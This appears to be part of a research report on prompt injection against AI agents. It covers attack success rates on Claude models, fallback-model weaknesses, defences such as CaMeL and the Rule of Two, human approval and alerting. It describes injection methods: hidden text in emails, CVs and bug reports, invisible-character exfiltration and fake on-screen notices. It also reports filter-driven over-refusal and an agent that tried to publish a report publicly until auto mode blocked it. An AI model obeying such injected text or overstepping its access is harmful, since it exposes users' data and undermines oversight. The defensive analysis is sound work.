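The share remaining ranges from 20% to 93%, but it would be about the same in every row if the probes failed independently of the models. Applying the 20% measured with Opus 5 to Sonnet 5 with thinking would give an expected success rate of about 4%, but the measured rate was almost 16%.

A likely reason is that nearly every attack worked on Opus 5, including crude ones that a probe catches easily. Sonnet 5 with thinking resisted most attacks, and those subtle enough to beat it may also have been subtle enough to get past the probe. But this can't be the whole explanation. With thinking off, 37.51% of attempts got past both Sonnet 5 and its probe, so the probe must have missed at least that share. Opus 5 with thinking resisted only about 9% of attempts. With the same attacks and the same probe, at least 28% of attempts against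 it would have succeeded, but only 18.21% did. Either the attacks or the probes must have differed between the models, and Anthropic doesn't explain which.

The shares are approximate because the rates with and without probes come from separate runs. With the older Shade attacker, the success rate against Sonnet 5 without thinking rose from 0.15% to 0.20% when the probes were on, probably by chance. The older attacker's other results suggest that probes, like models, do worse against better attackers. For Sonnet 5 with thinking, the probes left 30% of the older attacker's success rate and 81% of the newer one's. For Fable 5, they left 25% of the older attacker's and 39% of the newer one's.

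Probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but the attacker still succeeded in all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts each. To keep the chance of any success in 200 independent attempts below 5%, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.026%, roughly 700 times lower than the measured rate of 18.21%. The probes therefore help considerably against an attacker who sends a single email, but offer almost no protection against one who can keep trying unnoticed.

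ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying, when Opus 5 was launched, that layered defences reduce the success rate of prompt injection to about zero. The three layers he counted were the model's own training, the probes and auto mode. The September coding tests show that two of these layers are not enough against the newer attacker, but they don't refute his claim because they left out auto mode's tool-call classifier.

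### The same filter on another surface

The probes helped much less in graphical interfaces. They reduced the attack success rate against Fable 5 only from 2.50% to 1.93%, and the rates for Fable 5.1 (0.07%) and Opus 5 with thinking (0.18%) didn't change. Against Opus 5 without thinking, the attacker broke five of the 14 scenarios with probes on and four with them off. The clearest improvement was for Sonnet 5 without thinking, where the rate fell from 4.86% to 1.04%.

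The starting rates for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 with thinking are so low that an improvement would be hard to measure. But Anthropic's safeguards also left a large risk in this setting in February, when the starting rate was much higher. According to VentureBeat, they reduced the share of scenarios in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

In the same February tests, attacks on Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment never succeeded, even without safeguards. By September, coding was the weak point, and attacks on Fable 5.1 in graphical interfaces almost never succeeded. The models, scenarios and attackers had all changed, so a buyer can't assume that the safest use in earlier tests is still the safest.

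### When one filter weakens another layer

When Fable 5.1's filter against cyber misuse blocks a request, the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The user's task continues, but the older model then has to resist any prompt injection in the material.

In the test with the stronger Shade attacker, where attacks succeeded only through the fallback, about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8. If f is the share of requests that fall back, the product's success rate is

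f × s(fallback model) + (1 − f) × s(main model)

The filter, which was meant to prevent a different kind of harm, sent 64% of the traffic to Opus 4.8. The attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against the product as a whole and in none that the main model handled, so the success rate against Opus 4.8 must have been about 89%.

The older Shade attacker produced the same pattern. Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses for Fable 5.1, 99% for Fable 5 and 57% for Opus 5. None of Sonnet 5's requests fell back, which helps explain why the smaller model looked safer than the more capable models in this test.

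Fable 5.1 answered only the requests that the cyber filter had allowed, and these may have contained weaker or less typical attacks. The result therefore does not show that the model is immune without the filter. A fair comparison would give Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 the same requests with the filter off. Gray Swan had also trained the attacker against earlier Claude models, so its attacks may have suited Opus 4.8 better.

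Fallbacks don't always do this much damage. On Gray Swan's benchmark of attacks from public contests, 60% of Fable 5's runs fell back, and attacks succeeded in 1.13% of those, compared with 1.43% of the runs that Fable 5 handled itself. The benchmark's fixed attacks rarely worked on either model, so the benchmark could not detect a difference that appeared only under a stronger attacker.

paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, writes that every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. That holds for the coding tests. In graphical interfaces, one of the two successful attempts came through Opus 4.8 and the other did not, and some attacks in the browser tests also succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself.

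Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. A developer could have the system stop when a filter blocks a request, which would avoid the weaker model but interrupt some legitimate work. If the developer keeps the fallback, the older model needs the same protection against injection as the main one. Buyers should ask what triggers the switch. Anthropic doesn't report how often the user's own task set off the cyber filter and how often injected text did. When injected text sets it off, an outsider would have some influence over which model answers.

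### Two filters in the browser

The best results for layered filters come from Anthropic's browser tests. Its staff prepared 110 scenarios that the models had never seen in training, with attacks that appeared in screenshots or in the text of a page. Each scenario allowed ten attempts, and a program checked whether the harmful action had taken place. The models ran inside Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work, first without filters and then with auto mode:

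| Model | Without filters | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64%, 10 scenarios | 0%, no scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09%, 7 scenarios | 0%, no scenarios |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28%, 2 scenarios | 0%, no scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04%, 18 scenarios | 0.09%, 1 scenario |

Across the four models, successful attempts fell from about 121 to one. This is stronger evidence than the zero successes against Fable 5.1 alone, which by the rule of three are compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.7%. But the four models faced the same attacks, so their results don't count as 440 independent scenarios.

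These attacks came from the work on Claude Opus 4.7 and were not revised to get past auto mode, so the table describes a static test of the filters. In the coding tests, the attacker had many more attempts and had trained on the scenarios, so some of the gap between the browser and coding results may be due to the attacker rather than the tool-call classifier. Anthropic also gives no browser results with only one of the two filters on, so each filter's contribution is unknown.

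The fallback problem appeared here too. Fable 5.1's sessions switched to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts, which accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. Roughly 17% of the attempts that switched to Opus 4.8 succeeded, compared with just under 1% of those that Fable 5.1 handled alone. Another 5% of attempts switched to Opus 5 because of the biology filter, and one of these succeeded. The only attack that got past auto mode, in a session with Fable 5, also succeeded after a switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and judged all the scenarios involved to be of low severity.

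Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so its customers can't buy the set-up that was tested without filters. The results without filters are still useful to a company that uses the model through its own software, which may not include the same filters. Such a company should take those results as its starting point and test whatever protection it adds.

### What the filters cost

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so the difference between their scores on ordinary tasks gives an estimate of how much the filters reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1. According to paddo, Anthropic attributed the loss to the cyber safeguards, although the affected tasks were unrelated to cyber attacks.

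Anthropic says the filters interrupt under 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* cites outside evaluators who reported that the model refused about 35% of the long technical tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam. The filters had classed science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8 mid-task. The two figures measure different things, but a laboratory or software company could easily face far more interruptions than the average customer.

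The evaluators could find these switches only in a separate log entry. A customer who doesn't read the logs might blame the main model for another model's poor answer, or assume that the main model's resistance to injection applied throughout the task. Evaluators should record which model handled each step.

Anthropic says Fable 5.1's filters block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. It has kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable of cyber attacks. False positives also affect prompt injection, because each one can send a harmless task to the older model.

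### Newer models

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in its system card. According to the card, however, the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. In tests of misuse without the production filters, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, and helped with legitimate security work more often. The model itself gives users fewer needless refusals, but preventing misuse depends more on the filters around it.

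Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, again has separate cyber and biology safeguards. The September results don't carry over to it, because a new model can change both which attacks succeed and how often the filters intervene. A buyer needs its attack success rates with and without filters, the share of requests that another model answers, and a separate attack success rate for that model. Buyers need the same figures for other developers' products, because scores on Gray Swan's benchmark don't separate the model's own protection from that of any layers around it.

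## Limiting what a misled model can do

Retraining and filters make attacks less likely to succeed, but in Anthropic's coding tests a persistent attacker still got through in nearly every scenario. A deployer can also limit the damage from a successful attack with deterministic safeguards, which are rules that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. For example, a payment system that rejects every transfer above £100 will reject such a transfer even when a hijacked agent requests it.

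David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose request it is carrying out, but a language model can't make that check reliably because it receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens. David C therefore advises designers to assume that whoever controls the text a model reads can also use the model's tools, and to work out the worst that person could do with them.

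### Matching privileges to the author

David C's rule, taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing.

Suppose an email assistant can search the inbox, read the calendar and send messages from the user's account. A stranger who writes to the user can do none of these things. When the assistant summarises the stranger's email, the software around it should therefore switch off all three tools. A hidden instruction to forward last month's messages then fails even if the model tries to follow it. For a colleague's email, the software could allow whatever the colleague is already permitted to do, such as checking when the user is free.

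If the assistant reads the whole inbox at once, it should have only the privileges of the least trusted sender, because any message can influence what it does next. The restriction has to last as long as the untrusted text stays in the prompt.

The rule prevents some useful work. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to answer an email with the information its sender wants, based on other recent emails. The assistant would have to read a stranger's text, read private messages and send a reply, so it can't complete the task alone if it follows the rule strictly.

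### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design in which an agent can use untrusted text without letting that text choose its actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. In one of their examples, an agent has to find Bob's email address in a group chat and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm:

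1. A planning model reads the user's request but nothing from the chat. It writes a short program that reads the chat, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the chat and stores it in a variable. The planning model can refer to this variable by name but never sees its contents.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the chat and returns Bob's address. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
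4. The interpreter labels the address with its sources and with who may read it. It also keeps track of which values depend on which others.
5. Before the interpreter sends the message, it runs a security policy. This is a short function that examines the action, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

An instruction planted in the chat can't add a step to the program, because the program's structure is fixed before the untrusted text arrives, as in a parameterised query. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, but a policy can then block the message because the address came from an untrusted source.

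### What the protection costs

With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

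*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo and measured a much larger loss. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code to their test, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Small details of the set-up matter because the planning model has to write code for handling each tool's output before any output exists. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a full description of every tool's output format to get reasonable results.

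In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences on five models. Their attacker revised each injection over six rounds, learning only how often each version had worked. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. The result is valuable because, as Narisetty and colleagues point out, most tests of such designs had used fixed attacks.

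Narisetty and colleagues ran their own adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to defeat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The test used one handwritten attack and a small model, so a stronger attacker might do better. The agent also completed fewer tasks while under attack, 27.1% instead of 45.2%.

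CaMeL seems to interfere less with task completion as models improve. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on industrial maintenance tasks, it reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points with the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Even with better models, these defences will make agents somewhat less useful, because some requests leave the choice of action to the untrusted text. Ma and colleagues give the example of a request to do everything on an online to-do list. A planner that hasn't read the list can't know which steps to write. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on requests like this, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on two more specific kinds. Benchmarks with few such tasks make defences look more practical than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences and found that, with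 most of them, GPT-4o agents completed more than half of AgentDojo's tasks under attack. On AgentDyn's own, less predictable tasks, every defended GPT-4o agent completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent.

### Extending CaMeL to other agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but in many systems one agent delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected with CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent and the database agent both kept to their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends notifications. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and planned an extra email that sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

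Their fix gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the fix. The test used a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so the 0% result is weaker evidence of security than the design itself. The researchers ran CaMeL without security policies, so these results don't show how well policies protect the data.

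CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues extend it to check the whole plan before any tool runs, using software that explores every path the program could take. The check can enforce rules about order, such as requiring an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as feedback and can repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. *SPA* (2026) extends planning and labelling to agents that keep information between requests, where text stored during one task could otherwise cause harm in a later one.

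Agents that work through a graphical interface are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in each situation the agent might meet. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, the protected system completed 28% of 109 tasks with a single plan, and up to 57% when a task counted as completed if any of five plans worked.

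Garby and colleagues (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, criticise CaMeL's fixed division between two models as too rigid.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CaMeL, doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose restricting what each agent is for. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six patterns, to which the table adds the main cost or remaining weakness:

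| Pattern | What it forbids | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Requests that the developer did not foresee fail |
| Plan, then execute | Untrusted text cannot change the list of planned actions | The agent cannot adapt its plan, and the text can still alter an email's contents |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can still get itself misclassified, and some tasks don't divide this way |
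| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools | The second model's answer may still be false or contain planted text |
| Code, then execute | The model must write a complete program before any untrusted text arrives, as in CaMeL | The text can still change the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The reply can't draw on details that the system has deleted |

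"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" suggests the map-reduce and dual-LLM patterns for CV screening. One model could read each CV separately and return only a score. An applicant could still use hidden text to raise their own score, but not to lower a rival's score or make the system send an email. The employer would need another check for inflated scores.

A short list of permitted tools is not enough if the tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant with only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. A planted instruction could still get it to find confidential files and move them to a public folder.

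### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives users a simpler test. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. External communication is easy to overlook because loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click can be enough to send data out.

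Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The suppliers fixed almost all of these flaws quickly, usually by blocking the way the stolen data was sent out. They can't do this for a user who connects tools from several suppliers, where one tool may read private files, another fetch web pages and a third send messages.

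The trifecta covers stolen data but not other damage, such as deleted files. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third element to include changing anything as well as communicating. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of the three properties within a session. If it needs all three, it should not act without supervision, which usually means that a person approves its actions. Meta shows three ways to apply the rule to an email agent:

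- **Restrict the input.** The agent reads email only from trusted senders, such as close friends, and so can't help with the rest of the inbox.
- **Restrict the data.** The agent works in a test environment without private messages. This suits development but is little use for managing real email.
- **Restrict the actions.** The agent sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft, which makes it slower to use.

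An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. For example, the agent could browse the web first and gain access to internal systems only after the software has permanently cut off its outside communication.

The rule leaves gaps. It allows an agent without private data to read hostile pages and act on them, so an attacker might still use it to send spam. A trusted sender may also forward a hostile message or lose control of an account. Meta says the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers and should supplement other precautions, including giving the agent no more access than it needs.

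### What products had adopted by late 2026

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT is a deterministic safeguard that removes most of the routes by which stolen data could leave. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, web browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* lists other features the mode turns off, including agent mode, deep research and file downloads.

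OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it on all plans in June. It is optional, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. Even with it on, a planted instruction in a stored page can still reach the model and distort its answer. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that connected apps may also have their own network access, so administrators have to decide which to allow.

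Some agents can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and programs they can reach. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reports that the agent OpenClaw can run its tools in a sandbox, but only if the user turns it on. OpenClaw's documentation warns that the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary".

These controls are coarser than CaMeL's because they block a whole capability instead of checking where each value came from, but they are easier for a buyer to verify. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, relies on a classifier, so it can make mistakes that a fixed rule would not. A buyer should ask which restrictions are fixed rules, whether they are on by default, and which features they disable.

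### Harm that stays within the rules

Limiting a model's actions does not prevent it from writing false text. If a hostile web page misleads an assistant into describing a failing company as profitable, the assistant has only written a summary, which it is allowed to do. The harm comes when someone invests because of that summary. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded this problem, and that it grows as people act on more text from agents.

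A misread image can steer an agent even when its plan is fixed. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, and the model that read the screen found the fake one, so the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. In another attack, small pixel changes to an advertisement made the model return the wrong place to click. Neither attack added a step to the plan. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using a second model to check the first, but versions of both attacks still succeeded.

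An attacker can also misuse an action that the user did request. If a user asks an assistant to reply to an email, a planted instruction may make the assistant hide private information in the reply using invisible characters. The recipient and the action are both correct, and even a careful user could approve the draft.

The labels can be wrong because most of these designs treat the user's own message as trusted, even though users paste in text from websites and other people's documents. The CaMeL paper also shows that private information can leak indirectly. For example, an attacker may be able to make the program fail only when a private value meets some condition, then learn about that value by observing whether the program failed.

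### Estimating the residual risk

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each agent reads two hostile pages a month, and each page has a 0.1% chance of hijacking the agent. The expected number of hijackings is

10,000 × 2 × 0.001 = 20 a month

If the attempts are independent, the chance of a month with no hijackings is about two in a billion. Over a year, a single agent has only about a 2.4% chance of being hijacked, so an individual user may reasonably feel safe while the company faces about 240 hijackings.

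The cost depends on what the agents are allowed to do:

| Permissions | Worst direct result of 20 hijackings |
|---|---|
| Summarise pages | 20 false summaries |
| Make payments of up to £50 a month in total | £1,000 lost |
| Search the user's inbox and email anyone | 20 inboxes stolen |

The success rate is the least certain number in this calculation. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 without filters succeeded 2.64% of the time. At that rate there would be 528 hijackings a month, and the agents with the £50 limit could lose £26,400. But as long as ordinary software enforces the limit, 10,000 agents could lose at most £500,000 a month in total even if every attack succeeded, which is an upper bound that testing can't provide.

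Incidents may also cluster, which the average doesn't show. If one hostile page works on every agent that opens it, a company could see no hijackings for months and then hundreds in a day. It should therefore limit its agents collectively as well as individually, for example by capping their total payments per hour.

### What standards and the law ask

David C tells organisations to be wary of any supplier that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He also advises them to train developers, constrain the system with deterministic safeguards, make attacks harder and keep enough logs to spot suspicious activity. He arranges these steps to match TS 104 223, an AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI. Under that standard, developers and operators should also give an AI system only the access to other systems that it needs, and assess the risk of that access.

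OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications. It recommends minimal privileges, human approval for high-risk actions, clear separation of external content and regular attack tests. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues suggests that application designers assume injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted input. Its examples include using several models with different permissions and giving models access to untrusted data only through well-defined interfaces. Both documents are voluntary guidance, but a contract or regulator may require an organisation to follow them.

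Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding but covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article sets no maximum attack success rate, but it lists adversarial examples among the threats to address where appropriate. It doesn't mention prompt injection, though its wording seems broad enough to cover instructions hidden in a CV.

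The duty to meet Article 15 falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. An employer that uses the system is a deployer, with separate duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An employer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on the Article 15 duty. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so the date may have changed.

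## Human approval and monitoring

People who oversee an AI system can approve an action before the system carries it out, watch for alerts while it runs, or investigate after something has gone wrong. Meta's Rule of Two usually relies on approval when an agent needs private data, untrusted content and the power to act. Approval only works if the person notices a bad request among many good ones.

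### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code's manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for these prompts in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and a 97% rate in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most approval prompts concern safe, routine commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. But people may turn down a plan because they want a different design, so the rejection rate doesn't show how closely they check for danger.

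The settings users choose are better evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many approval requests. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making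 its effect clear.

### Why Anthropic replaced the prompts

Anthropic tested human approval by hiring 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

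The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Using human approval together with the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

The study's testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. None of the commands were designed to get past the classifier, and Anthropic was testing its own product. Even so, these limits don't easily explain such a large gap.

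In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. It argued that the classifier was at least as safe as a typical user clicking through prompts, and that fewer interruptions let the agent work for longer. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work.

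In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Whether people notice a hijacked agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had compromised. Each person did three of nine tasks. One task was to choose the best candidate from a set of CVs, one of which contained hidden text that manipulated the ranking. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual, and the researchers counted "unsure" as a yes.

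Participants noticed something in 8.6% of cases and correctly described the attack in 2.7% when they saw only a general disclaimer at the start. The figures were 25.0% and 17.2% when an alert interrupted them because the agent's output was suspicious. These percentages are approximate because the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes. The alert appeared whenever it was needed, whereas a real detector would miss some attacks.

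Alerts helped most when the problem was easy to check. With alerts, the share of people who noticed a fake citation in an answer rose from 9.8% to 50%. The share who noticed that an email agent had leaked information and deleted the evidence rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Some people who missed an attack said the warnings had made them trust the system more. Technical professionals did no better than other participants.

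Human review can work well under better conditions. *VerificAgent* (2025) describes an agent that writes down lessons from its past tasks and follows them later. The researchers tried to plant harmful lessons in 60 trials, and 13 got past two automated checks. Human reviewers then found and removed all 13. They were reading short written rules and only had to look for bad ones, while Li and colleagues' participants were trying to finish other work. With only 13 cases, though, the reviewers' true miss rate could be as high as about 20%.

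### When the request looks legitimate

Even an attentive person may approve a harmful action if the approval request leaves out the facts that make it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice details into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

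Hossain and colleagues compared four ways of presenting such requests to 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of them to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's rule and a full log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
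| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of spelling out the combined effect is less certain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Real reviewers would probably do worse, since they rarely see an unsafe request and can get used to clicking "approve".

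Better prompts also take longer to read. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 28 more minutes on the fullest version than on the shortest. A company could accept the extra time for payments and external messages, but probably not for every file an agent opens.

The software that worked out the combined effect could also block actions itself. In attack tests on two small models, it reduced runs with an unsafe action from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software decide the clear cases and asking people when its records are incomplete. They add that an approval should cover only the exact action the person saw, so the system must ask again if the file or recipient changes.

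### What to log

People who monitor a running system depend on its logs. David C advises organisations to work out what an attacker might want and what normal use looks like, then log enough to tell an attack from normal use. The logs may include the model's full inputs and outputs, its tool calls and its requests to other software.

The log should keep the text exactly as the model received it, because a person may see something different on the screen. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a bug report opened in July 2026 for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The report looked ordinary, but it contained a comment, invisible on the displayed page, that was meant to make the project's own AI agent reveal an access token.

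Reviewers should pay particular attention to failed tool calls. An attacker often has to try several versions of an injection before one works. Early versions may lead the agent to call a tool that doesn't exist, leave out a required value or request a file it isn't allowed to open. David C suggests that a run of failed calls can reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it. Reviewers should check what the agent read just before the failures and whether other sessions read the same text.

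Failed attempts don't appear in the victim's log if the attacker practises on their own copy of the system. About one in five of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently studied the project first.

A failed call can be an early sign of trouble even when no attacker caused it. At Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

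### Nine real attacks among 5,000 alerts

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 10 are attacks. A filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless inputs. It catches nine attacks and raises about 5,000 false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is

9 / (9 + 5,000) ≈ 0.18%

or about one in 557. If each alert takes five minutes to check, one person would need about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks, to find the nine attacks. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.0009%.

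Attacks are even rarer in some real settings. Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments on GitHub, and found 43 attacks hidden from human readers, or one in 3.3 million. The filter in the example would catch about 39 of them and raise more than 700,000 false alarms. Their count leaves out attacks written in visible text, so the true number of attacks is probably higher.

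Searching for known phrases doesn't solve the problem, because it also flags harmless text. When Nakibly and Babo tried it on one month of GitHub data, 116 of the 123 candidates left after automatic filtering were false alarms. Many were ordinary English or reports about prompt injection. Google had the same difficulty when it scanned the web, because research papers and security articles often quote attacks.

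### How common attacks are on the web

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. An agent that read 1,000 random pages a month would encounter an injected page about once every ten years.

Site operators had placed about 80% of these injections, often to keep AI systems from using their content or to identify automated visitors. Most of the injections weren't attempts to steal anything. The researchers searched for known phrases and then checked the matches, so they will have missed injections with unfamiliar wording. Agents also don't read pages at random, and an attacker can email a chosen victim directly.

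Google's repeated scans found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. The rise is hard to interpret without the underlying count, and three months is too short to establish a trend.

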